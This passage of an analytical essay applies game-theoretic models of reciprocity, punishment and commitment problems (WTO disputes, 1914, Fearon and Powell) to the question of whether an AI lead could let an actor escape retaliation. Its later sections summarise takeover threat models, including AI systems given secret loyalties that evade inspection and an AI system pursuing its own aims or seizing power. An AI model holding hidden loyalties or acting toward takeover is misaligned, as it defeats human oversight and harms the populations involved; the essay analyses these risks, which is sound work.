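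A follow-up study, *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2016), let players choose how much to cooperate. Each player chose a time from zero to five seconds. Both earned one unit per second of the shorter time, and whoever chose the shorter time also received a six-unit bonus. A strong player's fine now took six units from the partner, enough to wipe out the bonus. Weak and strong players in unequal pairs still chose equally high levels of cooperation, and fines from strong players again failed to raise cooperation. Colnaghi and colleagues cite this study as evidence that unequal punishing power promotes cooperation, a stronger claim than its results support.

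Cooperation survived in these experiments because the weak players could still withhold their own cooperation. In the 2015 game, both players got 1 unit from mutual cooperation, 0 from mutual defection and 3 from defecting alone, so ordinary reciprocity could sustain cooperation if each player valued the next round at least 2/3 as much as the current one. Players expected between 20 and 100 rounds, which gave them a strong reason to consider future dealings. The unequal fines were added to an existing sanction, the withholding of cooperation, which hurt both sides equally.

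The result changes when fines are the only sanction. *Punishment in bipartite societies* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models two groups whose members meet at random and can contribute to a common fund. Everyone shares the fund, so nobody can withhold it from a particular defector. Cooperators can fine defectors, but only those from the other group. Suppose the groups are equally large, five people meet at a time, and the fund doubles what they put in. A contribution costs 1 unit and returns 0.4 to the person who makes it, so defecting gains 0.6. If everyone else cooperates, a defector can expect fines from two people, and each fine has to exceed 0.3 to deter defection. Strong punishment of one group does not make up for weak punishment of the other. If one group can impose fines of 0.7 and the other only 0.1, members of the first group face expected fines of only 0.2 and have no reason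 to contribute.

The most favourable results for unequal power come from *Asymmetric Power Among Agents and the Generation and Maintenance of Cooperation* (Majeski, 2004). Majeski simulated states as simple programs that played repeated games with their neighbours. The programs needed points to survive, and the richest produced copies of themselves. Each simulation began with 50 programs that always defected and 10 that followed a cooperative strategy. Majeski then gave the cooperative programs extra power, either by adding a point to their payoff from every outcome or by letting them refuse to deal with poorer programs that often defected.

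Programs that always cooperated gained most from extra power, because they had no other protection. Across the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt, they drove out the defectors in 20% of simulations without extra power and 68% with it. The figure was 87% when the extra power was the right to refuse partners and 50% when it was the bonus. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat and grim trigger won every time without extra power. In Deadlock, neither kind of power ever produced cooperation.

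Majeski's results do not conflict with those of Colnaghi and colleagues, because he gave power only to programs that were already cooperative, and their fixed strategies kept them from using it to exploit anyone. The bonus also left R − P, the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, unchanged, so it made the powerful programs richer without making them less dependent on their partners' cooperation. The right to refuse partners worked as a sanction against defectors. The simulations are good evidence that a powerful state which wants to cooperate can help cooperation spread, but they provide little evidence about whether power makes a state more willing to keep its word.

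### Antigua's case against the United States

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of fewer than 100,000 people, had built an industry selling online gambling to Americans. In 2003 it complained to the WTO that American laws against such bets broke a promise to open the market to foreign suppliers. The Appellate Body ruled partly in its favour in 2005. It accepted that American laws could restrict gambling to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it treated foreign and domestic companies alike, because one law appeared to let domestic companies take online bets on horse races. In 2007 another panel found that the United States had still not complied.

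Antigua asked for the right to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, while the United States put Antigua's losses at $500,000. In December 2007 arbitrators allowed $21 million a year. That was more than 1% of Antigua's annual output, but only about $1.50 for every $1 million of American output.

A country normally retaliates by restricting trade, but this would have been almost useless to Antigua. It bought too little from the United States for American exporters to notice, and its own people would have paid more for goods and services they needed. The arbitrators accepted that restricting American services would not be effective, so they allowed Antigua to suspend its protection of American intellectual property instead, up to the same $21 million a year. Antigua could then let its companies sell American films, music or software without paying the owners. This would cost Antiguans less and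 target industries with influence in Washington.

WTO members gave Antigua final authorisation to retaliate in January 2013, and Antigua announced plans to do so. The United States called the plan government-authorised piracy and warned that it would discourage foreign investment and make a settlement harder to reach. Over the next decade, Antigua did not retaliate, and the United States did not open its market as the ruling required.

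Antigua faced both of the problems that weak states have with retaliation. The authorised amount was tiny for the United States, and by retaliating Antigua might have lost investment and the goodwill of a country it depended on. Antigua never retaliated, so it is unclear whether losses to a few well-connected American companies would have had more effect than the total suggests. Washington also had domestic reasons to resist, including the role of the individual states in regulating gambling.

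Larger trading partners gained something from the same dispute. In 2007 the United States moved to withdraw its original promise on gambling, which WTO rules permit if a country compensates the members affected. It agreed to open other service markets in deals with the European Union, Japan and Canada, but reached no settlement with Antigua. Brazil did better than Antigua in a separate case over American cotton subsidies. In 2009 it won the right to retaliate on a much larger scale, including against intellectual property, and prepared to do so. In 2010 the United States agreed to pay about $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers while the two governments negotiated, but kept most of its subsidies for the time being. Even Brazil's threat at first secured compensation rather than compliance.

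## When one defection can end the game

Antigua never used its right to retaliate, but it kept that right. When a state cheats on a trade agreement, its partner can still respond, if only weakly. In their conclusion to the 1985 *World Politics* symposium, Axelrod and Keohane pointed out that a surprise attack can sometimes destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, which almost never happens in economic disputes.

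In 1914, some German leaders believed that a war on the continent would permanently solve their country's security problems by changing Europe's borders and balance of power. If they were right, France and Russia would never be able to retaliate. Governments negotiating their debts in the 1980s had no such option, because a government that defaulted would still face its creditors when it next needed to borrow.

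### A model of a decisive attack

A simple model with made-up numbers illustrates how much difference this makes. A and B have the standard payoffs, and B follows grim trigger. A's defection now has a probability q of being decisive. If it is, B can never respond, and A gets V = 4 points in every later round, one more than it got from cooperation. If it fails, both sides defect forever, and A gets 1 point a round.

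A gets 5 points in the first round either way. After that it averages 4q + (1 − q), or 1 + 3q, points a round. A therefore keeps the peace if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ(1 + 3q)/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ 2/(4 − 3q).

| Chance that the attack is decisive (q) | A's average payoff in later rounds | Lowest δ at which A keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
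| 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.91 |
| 2/3 or more | 3 or more | None |

At q = 0 this is the ordinary threshold for grim trigger. At q = 2/3, A expects 3 points a round after attacking, the same as from peace, and it keeps the extra 2 points from the first round, so it will attack however patient it is. For A, this is equivalent to raising its payoff from mutual defection, P, to 1 + 3q. So a state that depends heavily on its partner can escape punishment as easily as a self-sufficient one if it has a good enough chance of disarming that partner.

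Whether A attacks depends on the value of victory as well as the chance of it. If A could get only 2 points a round from a defeated B, because B's people produced less under occupation, A would keep the peace at any δ above 2/3 even if its attack were certain to succeed. B is therefore safer if it can survive an attack or if it is worth more to A as a partner than as a conquest. The United States and Russia keep q low by hiding some of their nuclear weapons in submarines, which a first strike would probably miss. New technology, possibly including AI, could raise q by making the submarines easier to find.

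### When patience favours attack

In this first version, a more patient A is still a safer neighbour. But an attacker usually loses something in a war before it gains anything. Suppose A gets no points in the first round of its attack and has a 90% chance of success. A then averages 3.7 points in later rounds and keeps the peace only if 3 ≥ 3.7δ, so δ must be at most 0.81.

| δ | Total value of peace to A | Total value of attacking |
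|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| 0.8 | 15.0 | 14.8 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 33.3 |

In both versions, A compares 3 points a round with a weighted average of its scores from attacking, with weight 1 − δ on the first round and δ on later rounds. Patience makes peace more attractive when defection brings a gain now and a loss later, as with a broken tariff agreement, but it makes attack more attractive when the loss comes first.

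If A could also cheat in the ordinary way, peace would last only if δ were between 0.5 and 0.81. Below that range, A would be short-sighted enough to cheat, and above it, far-sighted enough to attack.

This reversal depends on the cost of war being temporary, because patient states have less to gain from wars that do lasting damage. If the fighting ruined part of what A hoped to take, so that V was 3 instead of 4, A would average 2.8 points in later rounds and would not gain by attacking at any δ.

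Economists had found a similar effect in more developed models. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, showed that the waste caused by conflict can rise with the value the parties put on the future. It also rises with the resources they start with, how fast those resources can grow, and the effectiveness of conflict.

*Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) presents a model closer to the one above. Two rivals can share a prize in every round, but each has to keep paying for arms to protect its share. If they fight, the loser drops out for good, and the winner takes the whole prize from then on without needing arms. Both rewards of victory lie in the future, so a higher δ makes fighting more attractive.

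McBride and Skaperdas tested this prediction with 72 students in Los Angeles. In each game, two students chose once between splitting a prize and fighting for it. Splitting gave each of them 20 points a round. If either chose to fight, a computer picked the winner at random. The winner got 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later round, while the loser lost 30 points in the first round and got nothing after that. Fighting was worth an average of 5 points in the first round and 50 in each later one, so it was the better choice when the chance of another round was above one in three.

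The students fought more often when the chance of a second round was 50% or 75% than when there was no second round. They fought about equally often at 50% and 75%, as players who care only about average earnings would. Forty of the 72 students fought more often as the chance of a second round rose, and never less often at any step. Three always fought and five never did.

### Why the two sides may fail to strike a bargain

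An attack is wasteful even when the attacker gains from it. Peace gives A and B 6 points a round between them, while a successful attack leaves 4 for the winner and, we assume, none for the loser. B should therefore be willing to give A some of its points to keep the peace. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, regards this as the central puzzle about war. Because fighting is wasteful, there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to war, so a theory of war has to explain why they do not reach it.

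If only A can attack, B can prevent it by giving A some of its points. At δ = 0.9, attacking is worth as much to A as 3.33 points a round. If B gives A 0.4 points every round, A gets 3.4 and has no reason to attack, while B keeps 2.6. If B has the same chance of a decisive attack on A, however, each side needs at least 3.33 points a round to stay at peace. Cooperation produces only 6 in total, so any division leaves at least one side better off attacking first.

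Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. The prospect of many future meetings does not help, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate.

He derives a general condition for this. Let p₁ be A's chance of winning if it attacks first, p₂ its chance if B attacks first, and c₁ and c₂ the two sides' costs of war, as shares of what they are disputing. No division is safe if

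p₁ − p₂ > c₁ + c₂.

Suppose each side would lose the equivalent of 0.15 of the prize by fighting. If A wins 60% of the time when it strikes first and 40% when it strikes second, each side needs at least 0.45 of the prize, so they can agree on any split that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55. If the figures are 70% and 30%, each side needs at least 0.55, and together they need more than the whole prize.

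Only an improvement in the attacker's odds has this effect. Some weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely without favouring the side that moves first. Fearon argues that such weapons could make war less likely, since states that care most about survival would see fighting as a bigger risk.

### When power is shifting

Sometimes the danger comes from a state that is growing stronger. That state would like to promise moderation in return for being left alone now, but its rival knows that it can demand more once it is stronger. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, meaning that a deal both sides would prefer fails because one of them will later have reason to break it.

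Suppose A and B divide 1 point a round. B has a 70% chance of winning a war now, but only a 30% chance from the next round on. The winner of a war takes the whole point in every round, including the first, and each side loses 0.2 points once from fighting. To avoid war now, A can at most give B the whole point in the first round. After that, A will offer the weakened B only just enough to stop it from fighting.

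| δ | Value to B of fighting now | Most that B can get from peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.7 | 2.13 | 1.56 |

B fights if δ is above 0.5. With the standard payoffs, grim trigger happens to need the same threshold before it can sustain cooperation, so the same increase in patience that makes a trade agreement possible would make this war more likely.

Fearon stresses that a declining state such as B fights because of the peace it would later have to accept. This can happen even if B does not fear an attack and, as in the model, both sides understand each other perfectly. He notes that the historian A. J. P. Taylor thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 had begun as a preventive war.

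Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that shifting power and first-strike advantages cause war in the same way. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power between rounds is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the total being divided minus what each side could get by fighting. A first-strike advantage produces a hidden shift of this kind, because a state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first.

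The speed of a shift in power can matter more than its total size. If war destroys a fifth of everything the two sides are dividing, and both are very patient, Powell's condition for war is met when the rising state's chance of winning jumps by more than 25 percentage points in one round. A single jump of 40 points would meet the condition, but four steps of 10 points each would not, because the rising state could compensate its rival at each step.

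Powell's model also qualifies the claim about patience. In Fearon's version, war causes a single loss that matters little to very patient states, so even a small rise in one side's power can lead to war. In Powell's version, war destroys a share of all future benefits, and patient states still fight, but only over large and rapid shifts in power.

Concessions can shift power too. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. In a later model that Powell describes, Fearon found that such disputes need not end in war if each concession changes the military balance only slightly, since the stronger side can then take a little at a time. War becomes possible when a single concession,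 such as giving up a mountain pass, changes the balance abruptly. Powell calculates that the change would have to be large if war does lasting damage.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that these arguments explain why a declining state would start a war but not how the war would help. They model war as a series of battles, with chances to settle along the way. If the rising state loses but survives, it may recover, and the same problem will return. The models above avoid this difficulty by assuming that one war settles the matter permanently, but few wars have done so.

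### An experiment with shifting power

Historians can rarely measure how much a government cared about the future, so Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested Fearon's model in the laboratory, using the figures in the example above. In every round, a student in A's position proposed how to divide 1 point, and a student in B's position accepted or rejected the proposal. A rejection started a lottery that took 0.2 points from each student and gave the winner the whole point for the rest of the game. A's chance of winning rose from 30% in the first round to 70% afterwards.

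The chance of another round was 0.3 in one set of sessions and 0.7 in the other, with 36 students in each set. Every student met each of the 11 others in the session once, then repeated the series. The theory predicts that A will offer 0.73 in the first round and B will accept when the chance is 0.3, and that B will reject any offer when it is 0.7. The table shows how often B rejected first-round offers in the second series.

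| Size of offer to B | Chance of another round 0.3 | Chance of another round 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 51% | 63% |
| At least 0.5 | 45% | 61% |
| At least 0.7 | 35% | 61% |

The difference is in the predicted direction, and it is clearest for generous offers. Across offers of all sizes, the evidence is weaker (p = 0.08), and rejection rates were almost the same in the first series (55% and 54%). Tingley attributes the change to learning.

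Rejections were far too common at 0.3, where the theory predicts none. One reason is that A players' offers averaged only 0.63 even in the second series, so many were too low to be worth accepting. At 0.7, more than a third of B players accepted deals that they should have refused under the theory. The experiment supports the claim that a longer future can make a declining side more willing to fight, but it gives little reason to trust the model's exact predictions. Tingley tried only one size of shift and one cost of fighting.

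### Germany in 1914

German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia's military strength was growing fast. Fearon observes that a stronger Russia could have harmed Germany without attacking it, by pursuing a bolder policy in the Balkans. German leaders thought such a policy would threaten the stability of their ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint to avoid a war, but no one could have enforced the promise. A stronger Russia could have pressed a little harder without provoking a war, so it would have had reason to do so.

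Fearon doubts that this fear was enough to cause the war. At the start of the crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed plan for preventive war. He thinks their fear of decline made them more willing to take the risk.

He also doubts that the advantage of striking first was decisive. European leaders had lived in peace with the same weapons until July 1914. They began to worry about moving first only late in the crisis, and even then they saw political drawbacks to it. More probably, the belief in a first-strike advantage left fewer settlements both sides could accept, so a few warlike signals were enough to commit them to fighting.

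In his symposium paper on 1914, Stephen Van Evera called the shadow of the future short because many Europeans expected that a war or a peaceful shift in power would soon decide who controlled Europe. But a government that goes to war for permanent security cares a great deal about the future. In the terms of the first model, German leaders who went to war for this reason had a high δ and a high estimate of q. They overestimated q. The advance into France stalled within weeks, and Germany lost the war four years later.

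McBride and Skaperdas add that the fighting continued long after both sides had learned in the trenches how evenly matched they were. They suggest that the governments kept fighting for the prospect of lasting dominance. Other explanations are possible, including that any government would have found it hard to tell its people that so many soldiers had died for nothing.

### When a partner's larger gain becomes a threat

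The possibility of a decisive attack also helps settle part of the dispute between Grieco and Keohane over Grieco's claim that states fear a partner's larger gains even if neither side cheats. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Robert Powell worked out when this fear makes sense. States in his model care only about how much they get in the end. If a state would lose little by using force, the side that gains more can turn its advantage into a successful attack, so the other side refuses to cooperate. If using force would do a state great harm, the advantage has no military use, and unequal gains do not prevent an agreement.

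On this account, states worry about relative gains because of their situation, not because they value being ahead. Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, therefore objects to Grieco's view that any description of a state's goals must include a separate concern for relative gains.

Suppose, in the first model, that trade with B helps A build up its forces and raises the chance that an attack by A would be decisive from 0 to 0.5. The δ that A needs to keep the peace then rises from 0.5 to 0.8, which could be reason enough for B to refuse the trade. If conquest were worth only 2 points a round to A, the same change would raise the required δ only to 0.57.

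In a reply to Grieco the same year, Duncan Snidal argued that relative gains matter much less when there are many states. Suppose an agreement gives A 3 points and B 4. If A and B are the only states, A has fallen behind by 1 point. If there are eight others of similar size, A has fallen 1 point behind B but moved 3 points ahead of each of the rest. If A refused the agreement, it would give up those gains to avoid falling 1 point behind B.

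Snidal's argument is strongest if A worries about every other state roughly equally. It is weaker if B is A's main rival, and weaker still if B's extra gains could make an attack on A decisive. A's lead over the other eight states would then protect A only if those states were willing to help defend it.

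## How AI could remove the cost of defection

A state that breaks an agreement risks that others will withhold what it needs, harm it, catch it early, or survive its first move well enough to respond. A large lead in AI could reduce all of these risks. Together, what others can withhold and the harm they can do determine their retaliation capacity, R − P. The detection lag in Fearon's model is the time they take to notice and answer a defection, and q is the chance that they can never answer it.

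An AI-dominant actor is one that others cannot seriously punish because of its lead in AI. No such actor exists in late 2026. The arguments that one could emerge are forecasts. Evidence about today's AI companies can make these forecasts more or less plausible but cannot prove or disprove them.

### People who control AI, and AI that acts for itself

An AI-dominant actor could be a group of people who control the leading systems, such as a government, a company or a faction inside either. It could also be an AI system pursuing its own aims, and retaliation would work differently against it.

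People can lose property, office and freedom, and they want many things that only other people can give them, so their opponents have a rough idea of their payoffs. An AI system would need chips, electricity and repairs, but it might not care about most of what sanctions take from a government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that copying an AI system takes only computing power, so destroying one copy might hardly hurt it. Others might also not know how it ranked the game's four outcomes. If it preferred mutual defection to mutual cooperation, the game would be Deadlock, and there would be no bargain for retaliation to enforce.

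*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about small groups that use AI to seize control of a country. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader argued that such a group would make it easier for an AI system to seize power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust the system and could not easily use other people to control it.

### Labour, taxes and soldiers

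Governments depend on the people they govern, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken this dependence. They claim that economies and states serve people fairly well at present, but that nothing guarantees this will continue. People influence economies and states deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but also simply by being needed. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour. If AI does the work instead, people lose both kinds of influence. Economies and states also reward some conduct that harms people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. Wealth brings political influence, so losses in one area spread to others. In the end, without anyone plotting it, people might be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, even to keep themselves alive.

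For states, the argument concerns their reliance on people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which can pay less attention to what their people want because they live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their people's work. A government that taxed the profits of AI companies could be in a similar position.

In the tariff example, let A be a government and B its population. If B stops working and paying taxes, A's payoff falls from 3 points to 1, and A's threshold for cooperation is 0.5. If machines can replace half of what B supplies, A's payoff falls only to 2 points and the threshold rises to 0.67. If they can replace nine-tenths, the payoff falls only to 2.8 and the threshold rises to 0.91. If δ reflects only the chance of another round, the two sides would need to expect two rounds in the first case, three in the second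 and eleven in the third. Replacing the first half of B's work therefore adds far fewer rounds than replacing the next four-tenths.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then to replace employees level by level. Once AI outperforms even the most talented people, they argue, capital, natural resources and control over AI become much more important than human work. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier version of one of their essays, counts factories and data centres as capital, as well as money. Governments and companies then get little back from investing in people, and Drago calls this loss of incentive the intelligence curse. His earlier essay, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, lists education, salaries and welfare among the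 things governments and companies would stop paying for.

Oil states are the best present evidence for these forecasts, but the evidence is mixed. Norway has kept a responsive government despite its oil, probably because it was an established democracy before it found any. Oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries, so they do not show what would happen if a government needed almost nobody.

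AI may not replace people that thoroughly. Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions, high costs and sceptical managers could slow the process, and they think robots that can do physical work are further off than AI that can do office work. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi go further. In *AI as Social Technology*, a May 2026 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they deny that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, would lead to a bureaucracy without humans. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the mechanism in such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. But voters might turn against AI while their votes still counted, or people without wages might no longer be able to buy what companies sold. Either could interrupt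 progress by reducing investment long before machines had replaced nine-tenths of human work.

These arguments about governments and their own people also matter to other states. A government that needs few soldiers and little tax from its citizens has fewer people at home who can stop it from breaking a treaty or starting a war.

### Markets and chips

States also depend on one another for supplies, and chips are the clearest case. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay its author calls speculative, notes that different countries carry out different essential steps in making them. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures chips for much of the AI industry. No country could do all of this alone without a severe short-term loss of output. The Netherlands and Taiwan could therefore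 retaliate against an AI leader more strongly than their size suggests by cutting off supplies, much as China's rare earths gave it leverage over the United States in 2025. But both also rely on American military protection, which makes it harder for them to retaliate against the United States.

An embargo works only until its target can replace what it has lost. With the standard payoffs and δ = 0.9, B has to withhold cooperation for two rounds to cancel A's gain from a single defection. If A could replace B's supplies after one round, it would gain 2 points and lose only 1.8, so it would come out ahead by defecting. AI that helped a country rebuild an industry quickly could therefore weaken an embargo, even if the country depended on imports just as much when the embargo began.

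Forethought imagines that the United States has more than half of world output after developing AGI, and that all trade then stops. Even if output everywhere fell to a third of its former level, the United States would still have more than half of what remained. It could accept a short-term loss for lasting dominance, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms. Forethought considers a gradual withdrawal from trade more plausible than a sudden one.

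Dependence could also grow. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States, and an American AI system would need them to build anything. Forethought gives the example of an AI system directing German workers in German factories to make robots. The gains from such trade would be very large, so R would rise as well as P, and R − P might be greater than it is now. According to the essay, most manufacturing after AGI would by default take place outside the United States, even if the country leads in AI.

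### The harm others can still do

A population can stop working, and Kulveit and colleagues note that soldiers and police may also refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken that check, and a government with advanced AI might predict protests and stop them before they had any effect. Like a new source of revenue, these changes would raise the government's payoff from mutual defection.

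AI might improve a state's defences against missiles or hacking. In Giacomello and Lambertini's model, even a 50% effective shield was enough to remove its owner's reason for restraint if the other side had no shield. One participant in an online discussion of Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* was fairly confident that a country ahead in AI would become much harder for its adversaries to hack.

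For now, though, AI is also helping weaker attackers. In August 2026 the software developer Willison (2026) reported that Qwen 3.8 27B, a small Chinese model, matched a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a broad index of ability, although GPT-5.6 is presumably much larger. Anyone can download such a model. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks since September, as attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models.

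More attacks on A deter it from defecting only if they depend on whether it defects. Criminals who attack A regardless of what it does reduce its payoff from mutual cooperation (R) as much as its payoff from mutual defection (P), so R − P does not change. To retaliate with the same tools, a small state would have to hold back while A kept its word, be able to make clear to A why it had stopped holding back, and accept whatever A did in return.

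### Noticing and answering in time

AI systems that compare satellite images, shipping records and computer logs might find violations that human analysts miss, which would shorten the time between a violation and its discovery. But a lead in AI is harder to see than a new missile. A company can train a model and use it privately for months before a rival government learns what it can do.

AI could also shorten the time a state has to respond to cheating by increasing the gains from cheating. In Fearon's model, the longest safe lag depends on how much a state gains each year that its cheating goes unanswered. In the earlier example of two equally powerful states, each gets 0.5 points a year from cooperation, loses 1 point a year without it and can get 2 points a year by cheating. With a discount rate of 10%, each side has 6.9 years to respond. If AI let one state get 5 points a year by cheating,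 that state's limit on rΔ would fall from 0.69 to ln(6/4.5), or 0.29, and the other would have to respond within 2.9 years. If governments still took as long as they do now to agree on sanctions, they could be too slow even if they detected every violation.

The participant in the Forethought discussion also said that stolen secrets may not help rivals keep up with a country whose AI is making discoveries much faster than people can, because leaks and spying happen at a human pace. This problem does not arise if progress continues at roughly its present speed.

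### A decisive move without a war

In the model of a decisive attack, once q reaches two-thirds, A cannot be trusted to keep the peace, whatever the value of δ. AI might raise q by making hidden weapons easier to find or by disabling an enemy's communications. Other decisive moves would not involve attacking another state.

People plotting a coup normally need help from many others, any of whom may refuse or expose them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could let plotters do without that help. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The developers of an AI system could give it secret loyalties that inspections would miss and that would take effect once the armed forces relied on it. Or a few people could keep exclusive control of the systems best at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking. Their paper analyses what advanced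 AI would make possible, and no one has yet carried out such a coup.

A country might also become dominant simply by growing. Forethought considers what would happen if AGI let countries turn output directly into more labour, which would produce more output and so on. Each economy would then grow faster as it got bigger. The essay uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's size at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The table shows a leader that begins with 60% of world output, with k set at 1/1200.

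| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 15 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 19 | 1,200 | 109 | 92% |

The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 20, so it can describe only part of any real path. It also treats the two economies as separate, with neither learning from the other.

One objection is that the United States has only about a quarter of world output, so if everyone else traded freely with one another, they would form the larger economy and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a leader needs more than half of world output at the start. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold in the Industrial Revolution and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have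 more than half.

Copying is a more serious obstacle. Countries behind the leader can adopt inventions without repeating the research, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. To stop copying, a government would have to prevent its own companies from selling AI services and robots abroad, at great cost to them. Forethought doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do this. A group that had taken power in a coup might be coordinated enough, and an alliance might block sales to an ideological rival by extending today's export controls on chips.

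Countries would have reason to hesitate before joining such an alliance, because they might be the next to be left behind. If 51 of 100 equal economies combined to outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks that a common ideology could overcome this fear, and that a single country would not face the problem if its government could prevent any split.

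Growth poses a problem for reciprocity because a country may outgrow the others without breaking any agreement. Its partners would then have no defection to punish until it no longer feared punishment. To prevent this, they would have to act earlier, against a country that had done nothing wrong, and they could put little trust in its promise of future restraint. This is Fearon's commitment problem, with AI causing the shift in power. Forethought's analysis deliberately leaves out military intervention by other states. The participant in the online discussion thought that even a small country could outgrow the world with a long enough head start, but only if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

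A Forethought essay considers a company less likely than a country to outgrow the rest of the world, but doesn't rule it out. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more machines and factories than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion worth. Starting with $1 trillion, it would need nine doublings. If each took a month, it could finish before a competitor caught up. The essay estimates about one doubling a year just after AGI. At that rate the company would need about nine years, and a government would have strong reasons to step in long before then. The essay's author later came to think faster growth more plausible.

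More ordinary forecasts give a much smaller effect. In a RAND growth model for 2025 to 2045, widespread use of AI agents raises annual economic growth by 3.8 percentage points. If only the United States got this boost and everyone else grew at 2% a year, its share of world output would rise from 25% to about 41% in 20 years. That would greatly change the balance of power, but the United States would still have less than the half it needs.

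### Who leads in late 2026

Several companies make the best public models, and their ranking changes quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, introduced a new version of its index on 27 October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and no model was best on all nine of its tests. The next day Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 17 November Anthropic led again with Claude Fable 5.2, and a new OpenAI model was second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A day later Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, which came third (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

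Google was well behind until the autumn. It drew level with OpenAI on 30 September, with a model that scored 23 points higher than its previous large one from about seven months earlier (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Which company leads also depends on the test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first in late November, using 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026).

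Models that anyone can download are further behind. The best one already released scored 32 on the October index, 26 points below the leader. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its developer had not yet released, scored 46. On the previous version of the index, the best open model was only 3 points behind the leader. The gap may have grown partly because the new version uses more private questions, which developers cannot train on. Google gained 23 points in seven months, which suggests that even a 26-point gap represents only months of progress, but this is a rough guide because Google's gain was on the older version.

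This is good evidence that no company has a secure lead in AI today, but much weaker evidence that no country does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American, while the strongest open models are mostly Chinese. Competition among the three companies limits what any one of them can do, but it would not protect other states from an American government that took control of all of them. Public rankings also leave out models that companies keep to themselves. Gemini 4 Carbon reached first place when only selected users had access to it.

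The size of a lead on an index is also a poor measure of whether others can retaliate. A company could lead by 20 points and still depend on foreign chips, its own government's permission and customers who could leave. A much smaller lead might be enough to prevent retaliation if it included a way to disable other countries' weapons.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a speed set more by people and organisations than by the technology. For example, a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, however fast AI discovers it. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They have begun testing whether AI agents can do open-ended research, which matters because many forecasts of a runaway lead assume that AI will soon improve itself. In the first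 tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. These results are for the agents of 2026, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

Their argument is most convincing for the economy, where companies, regulators and customers all have to change what they do. It applies less to hacking or weapons design, since a small group can use a new method of attack without waiting for anyone else to reorganise. Where the argument holds, peaceful adjustment is easier, because bargaining in Powell's model is less likely to break down when power shifts gradually than when it shifts suddenly.

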